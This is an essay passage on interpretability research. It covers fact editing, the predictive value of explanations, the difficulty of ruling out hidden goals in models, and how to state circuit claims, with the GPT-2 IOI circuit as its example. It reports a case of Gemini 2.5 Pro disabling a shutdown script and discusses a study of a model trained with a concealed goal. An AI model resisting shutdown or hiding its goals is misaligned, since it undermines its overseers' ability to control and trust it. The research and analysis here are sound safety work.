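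Someone editing a model needs to know more than where a fact is located. Vilas and colleagues describe research on how GPT models recall facts, in which Hase and colleagues found that editing the part that carries a fact does not necessarily change the fact effectively. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have misjudged what the MLP layers do because nobody had worked out the steps of the computation. An editor can test whether an edit changes the fact by trying it, but side effects are harder to check because they could appear in any other behaviour.

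**Prediction** needs a correct account of the computation over a stated range of inputs. Classifiers built from a few autoencoder features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data, although the DeepMind team expected them to because people could understand them. So an explanation that people can understand may not hold on other data.

The same team had more success with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by being told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They predicted that it would comply if the prompt said that shutdown took priority, and it always did. Their explanation was enough to predict the model's behaviour on a new prompt correctly, even though it includes none of the model's components and would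 score nothing as a circuit.

**Ruling out a hidden mechanism** is much harder. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked researchers who did not know the goal to find it. Such an exercise can show that a method is able to find a planted goal, but it gives weaker grounds for concluding that a model has no hidden goal when the method finds none. Suppose investigators found the planted goal in all 20 models they tested. A method that misses 14% of such goals would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The 14% figure also applies only to goals like the planted ones, and a model that learned to conceal a goal during ordinary training might do so differently.

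Meeting the aim of detecting 90% of concepts 90% of the time would not be enough for this use either, because a hidden goal could consistently be among the 10% that the method misses. The two camps can both be right about their own examples because Gao starts with scheming, where an omission could be disastrous, while the DeepMind team's examples are mostly tasks where researchers can see whether a method worked.

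### Stating a circuit claim

These debates also suggest how researchers could avoid implying more completeness than they have shown. Lindsay recommends working out the conditions under which a part is sufficient. Anderson and Sternberg agree that a fuller wording is better where there is room for it, such as saying that activating a type of cell triggers a behaviour "in the absence of other deliberate manipulations". Researchers describing a circuit could similarly name the inputs, the ablation and the measure they used.

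Vilas and colleagues want explanations to describe what the system does and why, the steps it follows, and the parts that carry out each step. This separates evidence that a part matters from evidence about what it computes. That leaves coverage, which can be reported as a number, like the 76.9% for the copy-suppression head, or as a list of what nobody has explained.

A short statement of the IOI result might be that GPT-2 small uses 26 heads to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Here is the same result with the conditions included:

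| Item | IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Sentences from 15 templates in which one name occurs twice and another once |
| Method | Replace all other heads with their averages over similar sentences, leave the MLPs running, and compare average logit differences |
| Which parts matter | The 26 heads together keep 87% of the logit difference |
| What the parts compute | Name movers copy the name they attend to; S-inhibition heads steer them using a signal about whether the repeated name first came before or after "and" |
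| Not covered | What the MLPs do; why the model predicts a name at all; some combinations of removed heads, for which the circuit and the model differ by up to 87% of the intact model's logit difference |

Wang and colleagues reported many of these qualifications, but the short statement omits them. It also implies that the model will output a name, which it does not always do. The longer version avoids this because it covers only the choice between the two names.

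But researchers needed new experiments to discover the role of "and", which careful wording would not have revealed. Careful wording also makes the claim less useful to anyone who wants to know what GPT-2 small will do with a sentence outside the 15 templates.
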